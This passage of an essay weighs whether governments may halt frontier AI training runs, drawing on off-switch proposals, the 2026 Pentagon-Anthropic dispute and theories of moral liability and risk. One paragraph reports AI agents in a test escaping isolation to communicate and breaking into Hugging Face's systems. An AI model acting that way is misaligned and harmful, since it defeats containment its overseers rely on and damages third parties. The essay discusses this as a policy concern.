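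Estimating *q* is much harder. A single order that stops one company for a year probably adds almost nothing to the chance of permanent tyranny, since governments already close unsafe factories. An agency that can stop anyone could add much more. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance each year of falling to someone who uses it to seize power permanently. Over 50 years, that comes to about 5%. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the agency would have to prevent about ten risks as large as the one from the example run to offset this. That is quite possible if AI is as dangerous as Christiano thinks, but less likely if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right.

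Also, *q* is the difference between the risk of tyranny with strict controls and the risk without them, so it could be negative. Advanced AI might help somebody establish a permanent tyranny even if no government ever restrains its development, because whoever controls the best systems could watch a population cheaply and would need fewer loyal soldiers. thedavidsj is right that supporters of strict controls ought to count the risk of tyranny, but they should compare it with the risk in a world without those controls.

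### An off switch that several countries hold

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher do count both. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Soares proposed apocalypse insurance. Peter Barnett is not the Barnett who defends faster AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they urge governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They hope the world will eventually use it, perhaps for decades, but they mainly ask governments to build it so that halting is an option.

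Barnett and Scher reply to the worry about authoritarianism by comparing ways of reaching a global halt. One country might race ahead, gain an overwhelming advantage from its AI and then force everyone else to stop, which would give it enormous power over the rest of the world. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, had suggested that paths giving somebody such an advantage might be worth favouring in case the world needed stabilising. Barnett and Scher prefer a treaty that puts the same requirements on every member and that members enforce together, so that no single government can easily take it over. They conclude that this approach "runs relatively little risk of authoritarian control".

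Their own ratings of four possible futures are less reassuring. They rate each by the risk that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship. The risk is high if the US government races to build superintelligence, but only medium if the world builds an off switch or if governments leave companies mostly alone. So by these ratings, an off switch carries about the same risk of tyranny as leaving companies mostly alone, and it lowers the risk of losing control of AI from high to low. In the sum above, *q* is then roughly zero and the halt is well worth it.

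These are the judgments of two people who already favour a halt, and a scale of low, medium and high could hide a difference of several percentage points. Barnett and Scher also admit that AI may need closer monitoring than other banned technologies, because it can be hard to tell dangerous uses of the same computers from harmless ones. thedavidsj makes a similar point about uranium. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question how to secure an off switch against people who want to use it to grab power.

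### Building the brakes before using them

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports much of this programme but concedes more of the case against it. He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. He starts from the premise that making AI safe takes time. He argues that if people accept that there are realistic situations in which humanity survives only by slowing down, but oppose slowing down even then, they have in effect decided that "our plan is to die" in those situations.

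He therefore wants governments to "build the brakes", so that they can slow or stop AI development if stronger evidence shows they must. This appeals to people who disagree about the danger, because someone who thinks the risk is probably small can still want the option in case he is wrong. Starting to build the brakes only once the evidence is clear may also be too late. Bostrom notes that international agreements can take decades, while people might have only days to respond to a new danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later.

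Carlsmith also thinks restraint may take less force than people assume. AI development need not be the prisoner's dilemma many compare it to, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, you have reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises your own risk of death by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that. Both sides could then hold back without being forced to, but only if each trusts the other and believes in the danger.

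Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within a single country. A regulator can require companies to show that a model is safe before they train it, and can approve or refuse the training without owning any AI itself, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. The power to stop development is then separate from the power that comes from having the model. Governments routinely regulate new technologies this way, so Carlsmith does not think doing it for AI would add much to their power.

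The separation is much harder to maintain between rival countries. An international inspector would need to see a developer's most valuable secrets to judge whether its next model was safe, and the United States and China would each expect the other's inspectors to pass them on. Countries might get around this by merging their projects or by letting one dominant power decide, but either would concentrate control over AI, which is Carlsmith's main worry about restraint. He would reduce the danger by dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring openness and giving the rules an expiry date, but he is not confident that this would be enough.

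Chip controls also weaken over time, because better algorithms let people train equally capable models with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of a paused leader's chips could catch up in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth in about four and a half. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated faster progress, about sixfold a year, which would shorten these periods to about 15 months and two and a half years. A pause would probably also slow progress in algorithms, since researchers need chips for experiments.

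To be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would have to watch researchers as well as buildings. Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require "extremely scary", much more so than controls on chips. He thinks a large group of countries could use chip controls to prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most useful for safety research. A ban lasting decades would probably need the surveillance he fears, so Huemer's problem applies to long pauses even though it does not apply to short ones.

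Carlsmith concedes several other dangers. Democracies that restrain themselves may lose their lead to authoritarian states, which could then use AI to dominate everyone else. He criticises people concerned with AI safety for dismissing this too quickly. Countries might have to enforce an agreement with cyberattacks or air strikes, which could start a war between great powers. Badly designed restrictions might provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. A delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Carlsmith estimates that a delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, depending on whether the aim is to protect civilisation as a whole or the lives of people now alive. The example run's 0.5 points falls in the middle of that range.

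He concludes that governments should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI, and that even limited or temporary success could matter a great deal. But he thinks the dangers of an actual scheme could outweigh its benefits even while a significant risk from AI remains. Someone who agrees with him could therefore support developing the ability to restrain AI and later oppose using it.

This assumes that brakes do little harm while nobody uses them. Bostrom calls the problem "turnkey totalitarianism". If the police install a camera in every home and promise to switch it on only with a warrant, a future tyrant will already have the cameras in place. Bostrom answers that a system could require several independent parties to agree before it operates, and that one built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. The danger also depends on which brakes a government builds.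 A tyrant would gain little from a register of large data centres or a law that lets a court approve temporary halts, but a great deal from a device in every chip that reports what its owner is doing.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The fear of abuse is harder to dismiss because governments sometimes coerce AI developers for reasons other than making AI safer, as when the US Department of Defense used its power over Anthropic in a 2026 dispute.

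Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes" in February 2026. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries and had never publicly given to an American company. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the label restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon.

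Anthropic regards this as unlawful retaliation for its refusal. The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is itself a security risk. This argument has some force, because an army cannot safely depend on a tool whose supplier might change how it behaves in the middle of a war. But Abiri also reports that the military kept using Claude to help identify targets in Iran in March, after the government had banned it, because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. That makes the danger look less urgent than the label suggests, though armies sometimes have to rely on suppliers they distrust.

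Each side has so far won one case. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the judge considered it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the department had sufficient grounds to see a risk to national security.

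On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile. It also said that he had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. The ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

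The Pentagon could have cancelled its own contract without coercing anyone, but restricting what other companies may use goes further. If the restriction was meant to make Anthropic drop its limits, it was a penalty for refusing and therefore coercion. It was closer to a safety rule for suppliers if the department simply judged Claude unreliable. In either case, the department was not trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, and it had asked for fewer limits on how it could use the model. A government that could also halt training runs on suspicion could have made a much stronger threat.

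This is one case, and it arose under purchasing laws that would exist even if nobody ever halted a training run. It supports the fear that officials would misuse a power to halt training, but it is weak evidence of how often they would, and one court did rule against them. Abiri instead uses the case to argue that legislatures and the public should decide whether AI helps choose bombing targets, and that the decision should not depend on one chief executive's moral courage. Leaving developers alone also leaves a great deal of power with a few people.

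Anton Leicht thinks national security agencies will take a growing role in AI whatever anyone prefers. In *Locked Down*, he warns that trusting them blindly could put the most advanced systems under the control of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". If he is right, the practical question is how to limit the agencies' power. A law could require officials who order a halt to give notice, state the risk they have found and defend that finding before an independent court. Officials would want an exception for emergencies, since a dangerous model might cause harm before a hearing could be held. A government that wanted to punish a company would probably use that exception, so a court would need to review any emergency halt within days.

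## Whether developers have lost or waived their claim not to be stopped

Officials should generally have to make a stronger case before such a court if the company still has a claim not to be stopped. If the company's own conduct has made it liable, a halt is much easier to justify and the company would be wrong to resist it. If not, the government needs a lesser-evil justification and should probably expect to compensate the company.

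Calling a developer liable does not imply that it is wicked. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan, 2005) distinguishes liability from desert. There is a reason to harm someone who deserves it even when nobody needs protecting, but others may harm someone who is merely liable only as far as their protection requires.

### Four accounts of liability

Philosophers worked out most theories of liability by asking whom one may kill in self-defence. McMahan's main example is a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control through freak bad luck and heads for a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up. McMahan thinks the driver has lost his right not to be killed, although he is not to blame. He chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others, so it is fairer for him to bear the harm than for the pedestrian to bear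 it. By contrast, a woman whose phone a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because she has no reason to think that making a call is dangerous.

AI developers are much more like the driver. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test in July 2026. Some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged every leading AI company to act as if this had happened to it. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, points out that it would be wrong for the woman to use her phone if she knew that terrorists were using phones nearby to set off bombs. A developer that trains a powerful model after that summer is in the position of the woman who knows about the bombs.

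However, the driver is liable because his car really is about to hit someone. In the example run, there is a 99% chance that the model would hurt nobody, in which case the company threatens nobody and has forfeited nothing. So on McMahan's account, a government that halts the run, even if it acts reasonably on the evidence, will probably infringe the rights of a company that was not liable. One can avoid this result by adding a right against risk, so that exposing people to a 1% risk of death already wrongs them. The company is then liable to whatever is needed to end the exposure, whether or not the model was deadly. McMahan's theory supports the halt much better with this addition, but a right against risk brings its own problems.

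Jonathan Quong denies that the careful driver is liable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, careful driving is a justified practice, so pedestrians have no right to have others refrain from it. He contrasts the driver with a frightened homeowner who mistakes an innocent stranded motorist for his identical twin, an escaped murderer, and aims a shotgun at him. Her mistake is reasonable, but she treats the man as if he had no right to his life, and Quong thinks this makes her liable.

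On Quong's account, much depends on whether training a model resembles careful driving. Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks gives some reason to doubt that it does, since most people cannot impose a similar risk in return. A company that thinks the public has no claim against a 1% risk of death makes the homeowner's mistake. But a company might wrongly believe that its model is safe, or it might accept that people have rights but wrongly believe that new medicines justify overriding them. A company that makes either of these mistakes does not treat anybody as if they lacked rights, so Quong's account seems to excuse it. David Clark objected in 2026 that the account is too narrow for these reasons. His objection is serious for AI, because most developers would probably describe themselves in one of these two ways.

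In *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Burri (2020) counts an activity as foreseeably risky if people may do it only while taking certain precautions. Driving meets this test, unlike switching on a light, and training a frontier model surely meets it too. But Burri doubts that choosing a risky activity is enough to make someone liable. Suppose a driver has a disability that makes walking painful and drives only because she must, while the pedestrian in an accident with her is happy getting around by bicycle. It seems unfair to make her bear all the harm just because she was the one driving. Burri thinks people should be held responsible for the risks they take only if they had reasonable alternatives, knew what they stood to lose and had opportunities as good as other people's. She concludes that liability plausibly requires fault if it is supposed to hold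 in unjust societies as well as just ones.

A large AI company has good alternatives, since it can sell the models it already has and train safer ones. Whether it knew what it stood to lose depends on whether the government had warned that it might halt training. Officials should publish the rule in advance, because announcing a possible halt after training has begun changes the terms of a gamble the company has already taken. A careful driver's chance of killing somebody on one trip is far below one in a million, so a company that goes ahead with a 1% chance of killing everyone is not being careful. It is at fault unless the benefits justify the risk, as Bostrom's calculations for people now alive suggest they might.

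Bazargan takes a middle position. He agrees with McMahan that the unlucky driver is liable to some harm, but thinks it harsh to say that the driver has lost his right to life. He holds that people are liable to harm in proportion to their responsibility. To use his illustrative percentages, somebody who is 5% responsible for a threat to one person's life is liable only to what a fully responsible person would be liable to for threatening a harm 5% as bad, such as a broken wrist. Any further harm needs a lesser-evil justification, which is easier to give than usual because the person who suffers the harm is at least partly responsible for the danger.

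Small shares of responsibility add up when there are many victims. In one of Bazargan's examples, a woman transports explosives with every reasonable precaution, and an accident threatens 20 people. If she is 5% responsible for each threatened death, her shares add up to one whole death, and he accepts that she is liable to be killed.

He writes about threats that will come true unless somebody acts, so one has to extend his account to cover a threat that is only possible. Suppose that expected deaths can fairly stand in for certain ones. The halt saves 40 million lives in expectation, and a company that is 5% responsible for the danger answers for 2 million of them. At $10 million a life, that is $20 trillion, or 2,000 times the halt's $10 billion cost. The company would be liable for the whole cost even if it were only 0.0025% responsible. But on the slow-progress estimate from the Forecasting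 Research Institute's panel, halting a run saves only 6,400 lives in expectation, worth $64 billion. A company that is 5% responsible would then be liable for $3.2 billion, and the government would need a lesser-evil justification for imposing the other $6.8 billion.

### Why a halt is easier to justify than killing

Suppose the pedestrian had a remote control that could stall the car. She could surely press the button without first asking whether the driver was culpable, responsible or merely unlucky. Philosophers disagree about the driver in the original case because the only way to stop him is to kill him. Many of McMahan's critics find it implausible that someone who has done everything morally required of him could lose his right to life. It is much less troubling to say that a company has lost the right to run certain machines for a year.

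A halt is also reversible. If the model turns out to be safe, the company can resume training and the government can compensate it for its losses, whereas nobody can compensate a dead driver. So one can reject McMahan's account of killing and still accept a similar account of halts.

Developers who are liable to be stopped are not thereby liable to harsher treatment. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) makes necessity a condition of liability, so if a painful pinch would stop a threat, the person posing it is liable to nothing worse. By the same reasoning, if switching off the chips would end the danger, the company's engineers are not liable to imprisonment, let alone to violence from private citizens.

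### The model, the other contributors and the customers

Any deaths from the example run would come from what the model did later, perhaps against the company's instructions, so the company would not kill anyone directly. Some philosophers think that people who enable a harm are harder to hold liable than people who cause it, but this seems doubtful in some cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who dips arrows in poison and hands them to a murderous archer seems morally on a par with him.

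The distinction between causing harm and enabling it normally applies when another responsible person's choice comes between the act and the harm. Few people think that today's models are responsible for what they do. Similarly, a tiger isn't responsible for what it does, and a man who lets one out in a playground can hardly say that he only enabled the harm. The distinction has more force if a terrorist uses the model to make a weapon, because the terrorist is responsible for that choice. The case for stopping the company would then depend more on whether it could have foreseen the misuse and taken precautions against it.

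Responsibility is also spread among many people. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a murderer holds his victim down in a bath while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water. A hundred litres are enough to drown her, so no single helper makes a difference. It still seems that she may kill one of them if she has to. Bazargan thinks that people who carry out a plan together can each be fully responsible for the result, but that people who act separately may answer only for their own small part. The engineers at one company work together. Rival companies act separately, but if each is training a model that could kill everyone on its own, each is like a helper who pours in all hundred litres. Chip makers and cloud providers are more like helpers who act separately and pour in one litre each.

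Many of the people who lose money in a halt have little responsibility for the danger. Large investors chose to profit from the gamble, but a nurse whose pension fund owns a few shares probably doesn't know she has a stake in it. Customers are not responsible at all. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Claude models in June, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order had not barred. According to Perez, Anthropic did not finish restoring access until 1 July.

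These losses fall under wide proportionality, the stricter of McMahan's two tests. A few weeks without a chatbot is easy to justify, but the deaths of patients waiting for new medicines would be much harder to justify. These patients have done nothing to lose any claim they have against the government, so even full liability on the company's part cannot justify the harm that a halt does to them.

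### A danger that is not imminent

The law of self-defence usually permits force only against an imminent attack, and a model in training may be years from harming anyone, if it ever does. But as with Walzer's supreme emergencies, what matters is whether gentler measures will still be possible later. If a captor plans to chain up his hostage on Tuesday and kill her on Friday, she may knock him out on Monday, because that is her last chance to stop him.

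In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett gives reasons to think that governments may be in the hostage's position. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. A government can therefore watch a small number of very large buildings until training ends, but afterwards it would have to watch every small cluster of chips that might hold a copy. Deleting the model does not solve the problem, because training creates many copies and nobody yet knows how to prove that a developer has destroyed them all.

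Barnett also considers which changes a government could undo later. He thinks it would be almost impossible to reverse the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model or the discovery of better algorithms, and difficult to reverse the spread of chips. He rates tampering with the devices that monitor chips, and the growth of AI companies' political influence, as reversible. These ratings help show when waiting is reasonable. In the example run, they are a reason to stop the company before it finishes training, even if the model would do nothing harmful for years.

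Governments also need time to prepare. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes them as very slow and notes how quickly AI has advanced. Four years earlier, AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and now they do most of the programming at the leading developers.

The weak point in Barnett's argument is that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He admits this and concludes that governments should act early. But an official could say on any day that tomorrow might be too late, and nobody could disprove it. If that were enough to justify a halt, governments could halt any developer at any time.

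Barnett's own proposals are milder. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated and make companies report their models' abilities and any incidents. He says these measures do not amount to a halt. They would burden developers relatively little, so general evidence that the window is closing may be enough to support them. However, devices that constantly report where each chip is raise the worry about turnkey totalitarianism. Before halting a particular training run, a government should also have evidence about that run.

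### Quarantine and dangerous people

Governments sometimes restrain people who are not at fault. Mary Mallon was a cook in New York who carried typhoid without falling ill. Health officials isolated her in 1907, although she did not believe she was infecting anyone. They released her in 1910 on her promise to stop cooking. Five years later they found her cooking in a maternity hospital under a false name, and they kept her in isolation until she died in 1938. Officials first isolated her because she was a danger to others. By the second time, she had also been told of the danger and had broken her promise.

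An AI company has a weaker complaint about being halted than Mallon had about being quarantined in 1907. It chose to create the danger, it knows what experts say about the risks, and a halt does not lock anybody up. But officials could test Mallon for typhoid, whereas no test can show that an unfinished model is deadly, or reliably clear it so that the halt can end.

The law is more reluctant to restrain people because of what they might choose to do. The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan argues that someone who has begun to act on a plan to harm others can become liable to restraint before he commits the crime, for much the same reason that an attacker is liable to defensive force. Her argument would not cover a typical developer, who does not plan to harm anyone. Alec Walen, also a legal philosopher, thinks that the state should normally presume that responsible adults will obey the law,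 and punish them if they do not. His exceptions include people whom the state cannot adequately hold to account afterwards. Walen was writing about long-term detention, but his reasoning suits the example run quite well, because the threat of a trial can do little to deter a company if the catastrophe would leave no courts to try it.

People who accept quarantine often think the public should cover the lost wages, because the person in isolation bears a loss for everyone else's sake. A case from Bazargan supports this. An injured walker breaks into an empty cabin to bandage his wounds and call for help. Bazargan uses the case to show that a person can act permissibly and still be liable for costs, since the walker may break in but has to pay for the window and the bandages. By the same reasoning, a government that was right to halt a blameless company could still owe it money.

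How much the public owes a halted company depends on how far the company is liable. Nozick's principle would probably give a large developer nothing. On Bazargan's account, the public might owe the $6.8 billion in the slow-progress case and nothing in the example run. If the government fully compensated companies for every halt, a company could start a reckless run knowing that it would be paid to stop. A law could reduce this problem by compensating only companies that had promptly disclosed their test results and followed the safety rules.

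### What developers asked for in 2026

People can also give up a claim by consenting, as a boxer gives up his claim not to be hit by his opponent. In 2026 many AI developers asked for limits on their own industry, which raises the question of whether they gave up their claim not to be stopped.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees, warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman did not sign, but AFP's *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after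 security scare* reports that he thought developers might need to slow down voluntarily.

Amodei went further in September. He had thought that earlier proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposed three steps:

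- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
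- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk backed the call on the day it appeared. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that Altman committed OpenAI to the first step, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but thought the details needed work.

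None of this is consent to a halt. Employees cannot waive their employer's rights, and at least a quarter of the signers were anonymous, according to Deseret News (2026). A chief executive has more authority to do so, but his consent covers only what he agreed to. If a government required Anthropic to admit outside evaluators, the company could hardly object. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so his essay is not permission to halt the example run.

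The developers also asked for limits that would apply to everyone. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that many ice hockey players went without helmets because wearing one put them at a slight disadvantage, although they would have voted for a rule that made everyone wear one. A player who asked for that rule could not complain when the league adopted it, but he could complain if the league made only him wear a helmet. In the same way, a developer that asks for common limits can still object to a halt that leaves its rivals free.

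Consenting to a power is also different from consenting to every use of it. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe releases. But Perez reports that it wanted this done through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute, and that it contested the order. A citizen who supports having a police force may likewise object to a wrongful arrest, though one can fairly suspect a company of accepting regulation in general and opposing it whenever it applies.

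### Whether the request binds anyone else

The biologist Garrett Hardin described a similar problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Each herder gains by adding another cow to a shared pasture, and together they ruin it. Hardin argued that appeals to conscience do not help, because whoever ignores them gains an advantage. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He thought people accept compulsory taxes, which nobody enjoys paying, because voluntary taxes would favor those who didn't pay.

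Leading developers say they are in much the same position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing agreement among them that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can realistically slow down alone. Hardin's phrase fits what they want, but it doesn't account for the minority who disagree. If nine herders agree to a limit, the tenth has not agreed to it. China, for example, called the demand for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. A Chinese laboratory, or an American start-up that never signed anything, keeps whatever claim not to be stopped it had before its competitors spoke.

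One could reply that a company that races ahead while others hold back takes unfair advantage of their restraint. This has some force against a company that wanted the limits and then broke them. But a company that opposed them from the start can say that it never asked for anyone's restraint, so a government has to justify coercing it by the danger to the public. Hardin's majority is a majority of the people affected, and nearly everyone AI affects is outside the industry. Because speeding endangers pedestrians, a speed limit binds even the drivers who voted against it. A limit on AI can likewise bind a developer that never agreed to it.

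The developers' request is still useful as evidence. If people who have staked their careers and fortunes on AI say that it is moving too fast, a rival cannot easily dismiss the concern as ignorance. How much weight the request deserves depends on what they would lose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that kept every company in its current place would suit the leader. This is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rules that bind their smaller rivals, though it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere or that the danger is small.

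### "Others would do it anyway"

Developers who want to slow down but keep going have an obvious excuse. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, each company can slow only itself. A company that paused alone could lose years of work and leave the world no safer.

This is weak as a denial of responsibility. Each helper at the bath could say the same about the other 109. Pressure from competitors may reduce a developer's blame, as threats do for someone who commits a crime under duress. Theories that tie liability to fault would then require treating the developer more gently. Quong, however, thinks a mugger whom others mildly pressured into the crime is liable to as much defensive force as one who acts freely, because the victim's right is equally important in both cases.

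A developer might claim instead that it makes the world safer by staying ahead of more reckless rivals. Suppose its model carries a 1% risk, a rival's would carry 2%, and whoever finishes first prevents the other from finishing. The developer would then halve the risk by finishing first. This would be a justification if the assumptions were true, but every developer has a motive to believe them about itself, and they cannot all be the most careful. The justification also no longer holds once a government can stop the reckless rival too.

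The plea is a stronger objection to a halt that covers only one company. If a rival would soon train an equally dangerous model, halting the example run would at best postpone the danger. If the rival is more reckless, the halt could double the danger. On Bazargan's account, a company is liable only to harm that prevents, reduces or redresses the harm for which it is responsible, so it is not liable to a halt that saves nobody, however badly it has behaved. A government that takes the plea seriously therefore has to stop the rivals as well, including those in other countries.

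## How probability and moral doubt change what may be done

Whether a developer is liable to a halt can depend on facts nobody knows when the government has to decide, such as whether the model is deadly. An official who accepts a constraint against coercing companies that are not liable may therefore still not know whether a particular halt would breach it.

On McMahan's account, without the added right against risk, halting the example run has a 99% chance of breaching this constraint. Philosophers disagree about how much force a constraint has when a breach is uncertain, whether its probability is high or low.

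### Three rules for risking a breach

Let *p* be the probability that an act breaches a constraint. The strictest rule permits the act only if *p* = 0. Almost nobody could live by this rule, just as nobody could drive if people had a right to block every risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even mundane acts might break a forgotten promise. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives the example of criminal trials. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. But a court that required complete certainty of guilt would never convict anyone, and a court system that accepts less will eventually punish someone innocent. Applying the constraint only when *p* = 1 is no better, because almost nothing is certain, so the constraint would hardly ever matter.

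A more practical rule permits the act only if *p* is no higher than a fixed level *t*. If *t* is 5%, a government may halt a company only if the company is at least 95% likely to be dangerous and halting it does enough good.

Huemer prefers to weigh a rights violation by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that an act violates someone's right, *W* the number of lives one would have to save to justify violating it for certain, and *B* the number of lives the act saves on average. The act is permissible only if *p* × *W* < *B*. For example, if it takes saving more than 1,000 lives to justify an act that is certain to violate someone's right, then saving more than 10 would justify a 1% chance of violating it.

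The company risks breaching a constraint too, since its model might kill people, so one can apply each rule to both sides.

| Rule | Formula | May the government halt the example run? | May the company continue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never risk a breach | *p* = 0 | No, because *p* is 99% | No, because *p* is 1% |
| Keep the risk below a fixed level | *p* ≤ 5% | No | Yes, if the benefits are large enough |
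| Weigh the breach by its probability | *p* × *W* < *B* | Yes, if *W* is below about 40 million lives | Only if the benefits are worth more than 80 million lives |

The strictest rule forbids the company to train and also forbids the government to stop it. The fixed level is even stranger, because it lets the company risk 8 billion lives while protecting it from a year's interruption. This happens because the rule depends only on how likely a breach is, not on how bad it would be. Each constraint could have its own level, perhaps one in a million for killing everybody and 99.9% for interrupting a company, but choosing levels this way already involves weighing seriousness against probability.

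The weighing rule permits the halt unless wronging the company is as bad as letting 40 million people die, which nobody believes. (This leaves out the patients who lose by the delay. Counting them would reduce *B*.)

### Where a fixed level could come from

A fixed level also looks arbitrary, since it is hard to see why 5% should be acceptable and 6% forbidden. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) tries to derive a level from a principle that almost everyone accepts. Suppose you can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads and one that pays $2 if it lands tails. The second is better because it gives you the same chance of winning something and a better chance of winning $2. In general, one option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one level.

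Tarsney applies this to a man who has a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Suppose that keeping a promise is the best thing he could do and breaking one is the worst. If there is a 50% chance that he promised, painting has equal chances of the best outcome and a dull afternoon, while going to the game has equal chances of the worst outcome and a pleasant afternoon. Painting therefore dominates, and still does at any higher probability. So in the simplest cases, an absolute constraint forbids any action that is at least 50% likely to breach it.

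Tarsney's answer is ingenious, but it sets the same level for breaking a small promise as for killing someone. He admits this is a difficulty, though he allows deontologists to add stricter limits for other reasons. The argument also works only if the constraint is absolute. Very few people would say that a government may never interrupt a blameless company whatever the consequences, so his derivation does not give officials a level to use for halts.

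### Ten companies

A fixed limit on the probability that the person you kill is innocent has another problem, which *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) illustrates with two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each of them only by shooting him. You may kill someone who is doing this on purpose, but never someone who has no idea what he is doing. Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and the limit is 5%. You may shoot either one alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so it seems you may not shoot both.

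The same thing can happen with AI developers. Suppose ten companies are each independently 95% likely to be dangerous. Halting any one of them passes a 95% test. But the chance that all ten are dangerous is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so halting them all carries about a 40% chance of wronging at least one. Ten separate orders would each pass the test, but a single order naming all ten would fail it, even though the same machines stop either way. To reduce the combined risk to 5%, the government would need to be 99.5% sure about each company.

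Huemer shows that if officials always had to add up the risks they had taken, a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger evidence against the next defendant than a fresh jury would. Similarly, the government would need stronger evidence to halt the tenth company than the first, simply because it had already halted nine others. That seems unfair to the first company, and it would give every developer a reason to delay its case.

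The assumption of independence matters a great deal because AI companies use similar methods, so if one company's model is harmless, the others probably are too. If the ten were either all dangerous or all harmless, the government would have only a 5% chance of wronging anybody, but if it did, it would wrong all ten. The average number of companies wronged is 0.5 with or without independence. The similarity between companies makes the puzzle less pressing for AI than for skiers, although it does not solve it.

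### Judging each claim separately

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, keep the fixed level and apply it to each person's own claim. They suggest that a constraint rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each of the ten companies can object to its own 5% chance of an undeserved halt, but none can object to the 40% chance that at least one halt is undeserved, because no single company faces that risk. On this view, the government may halt all ten, whether with one order or with ten.

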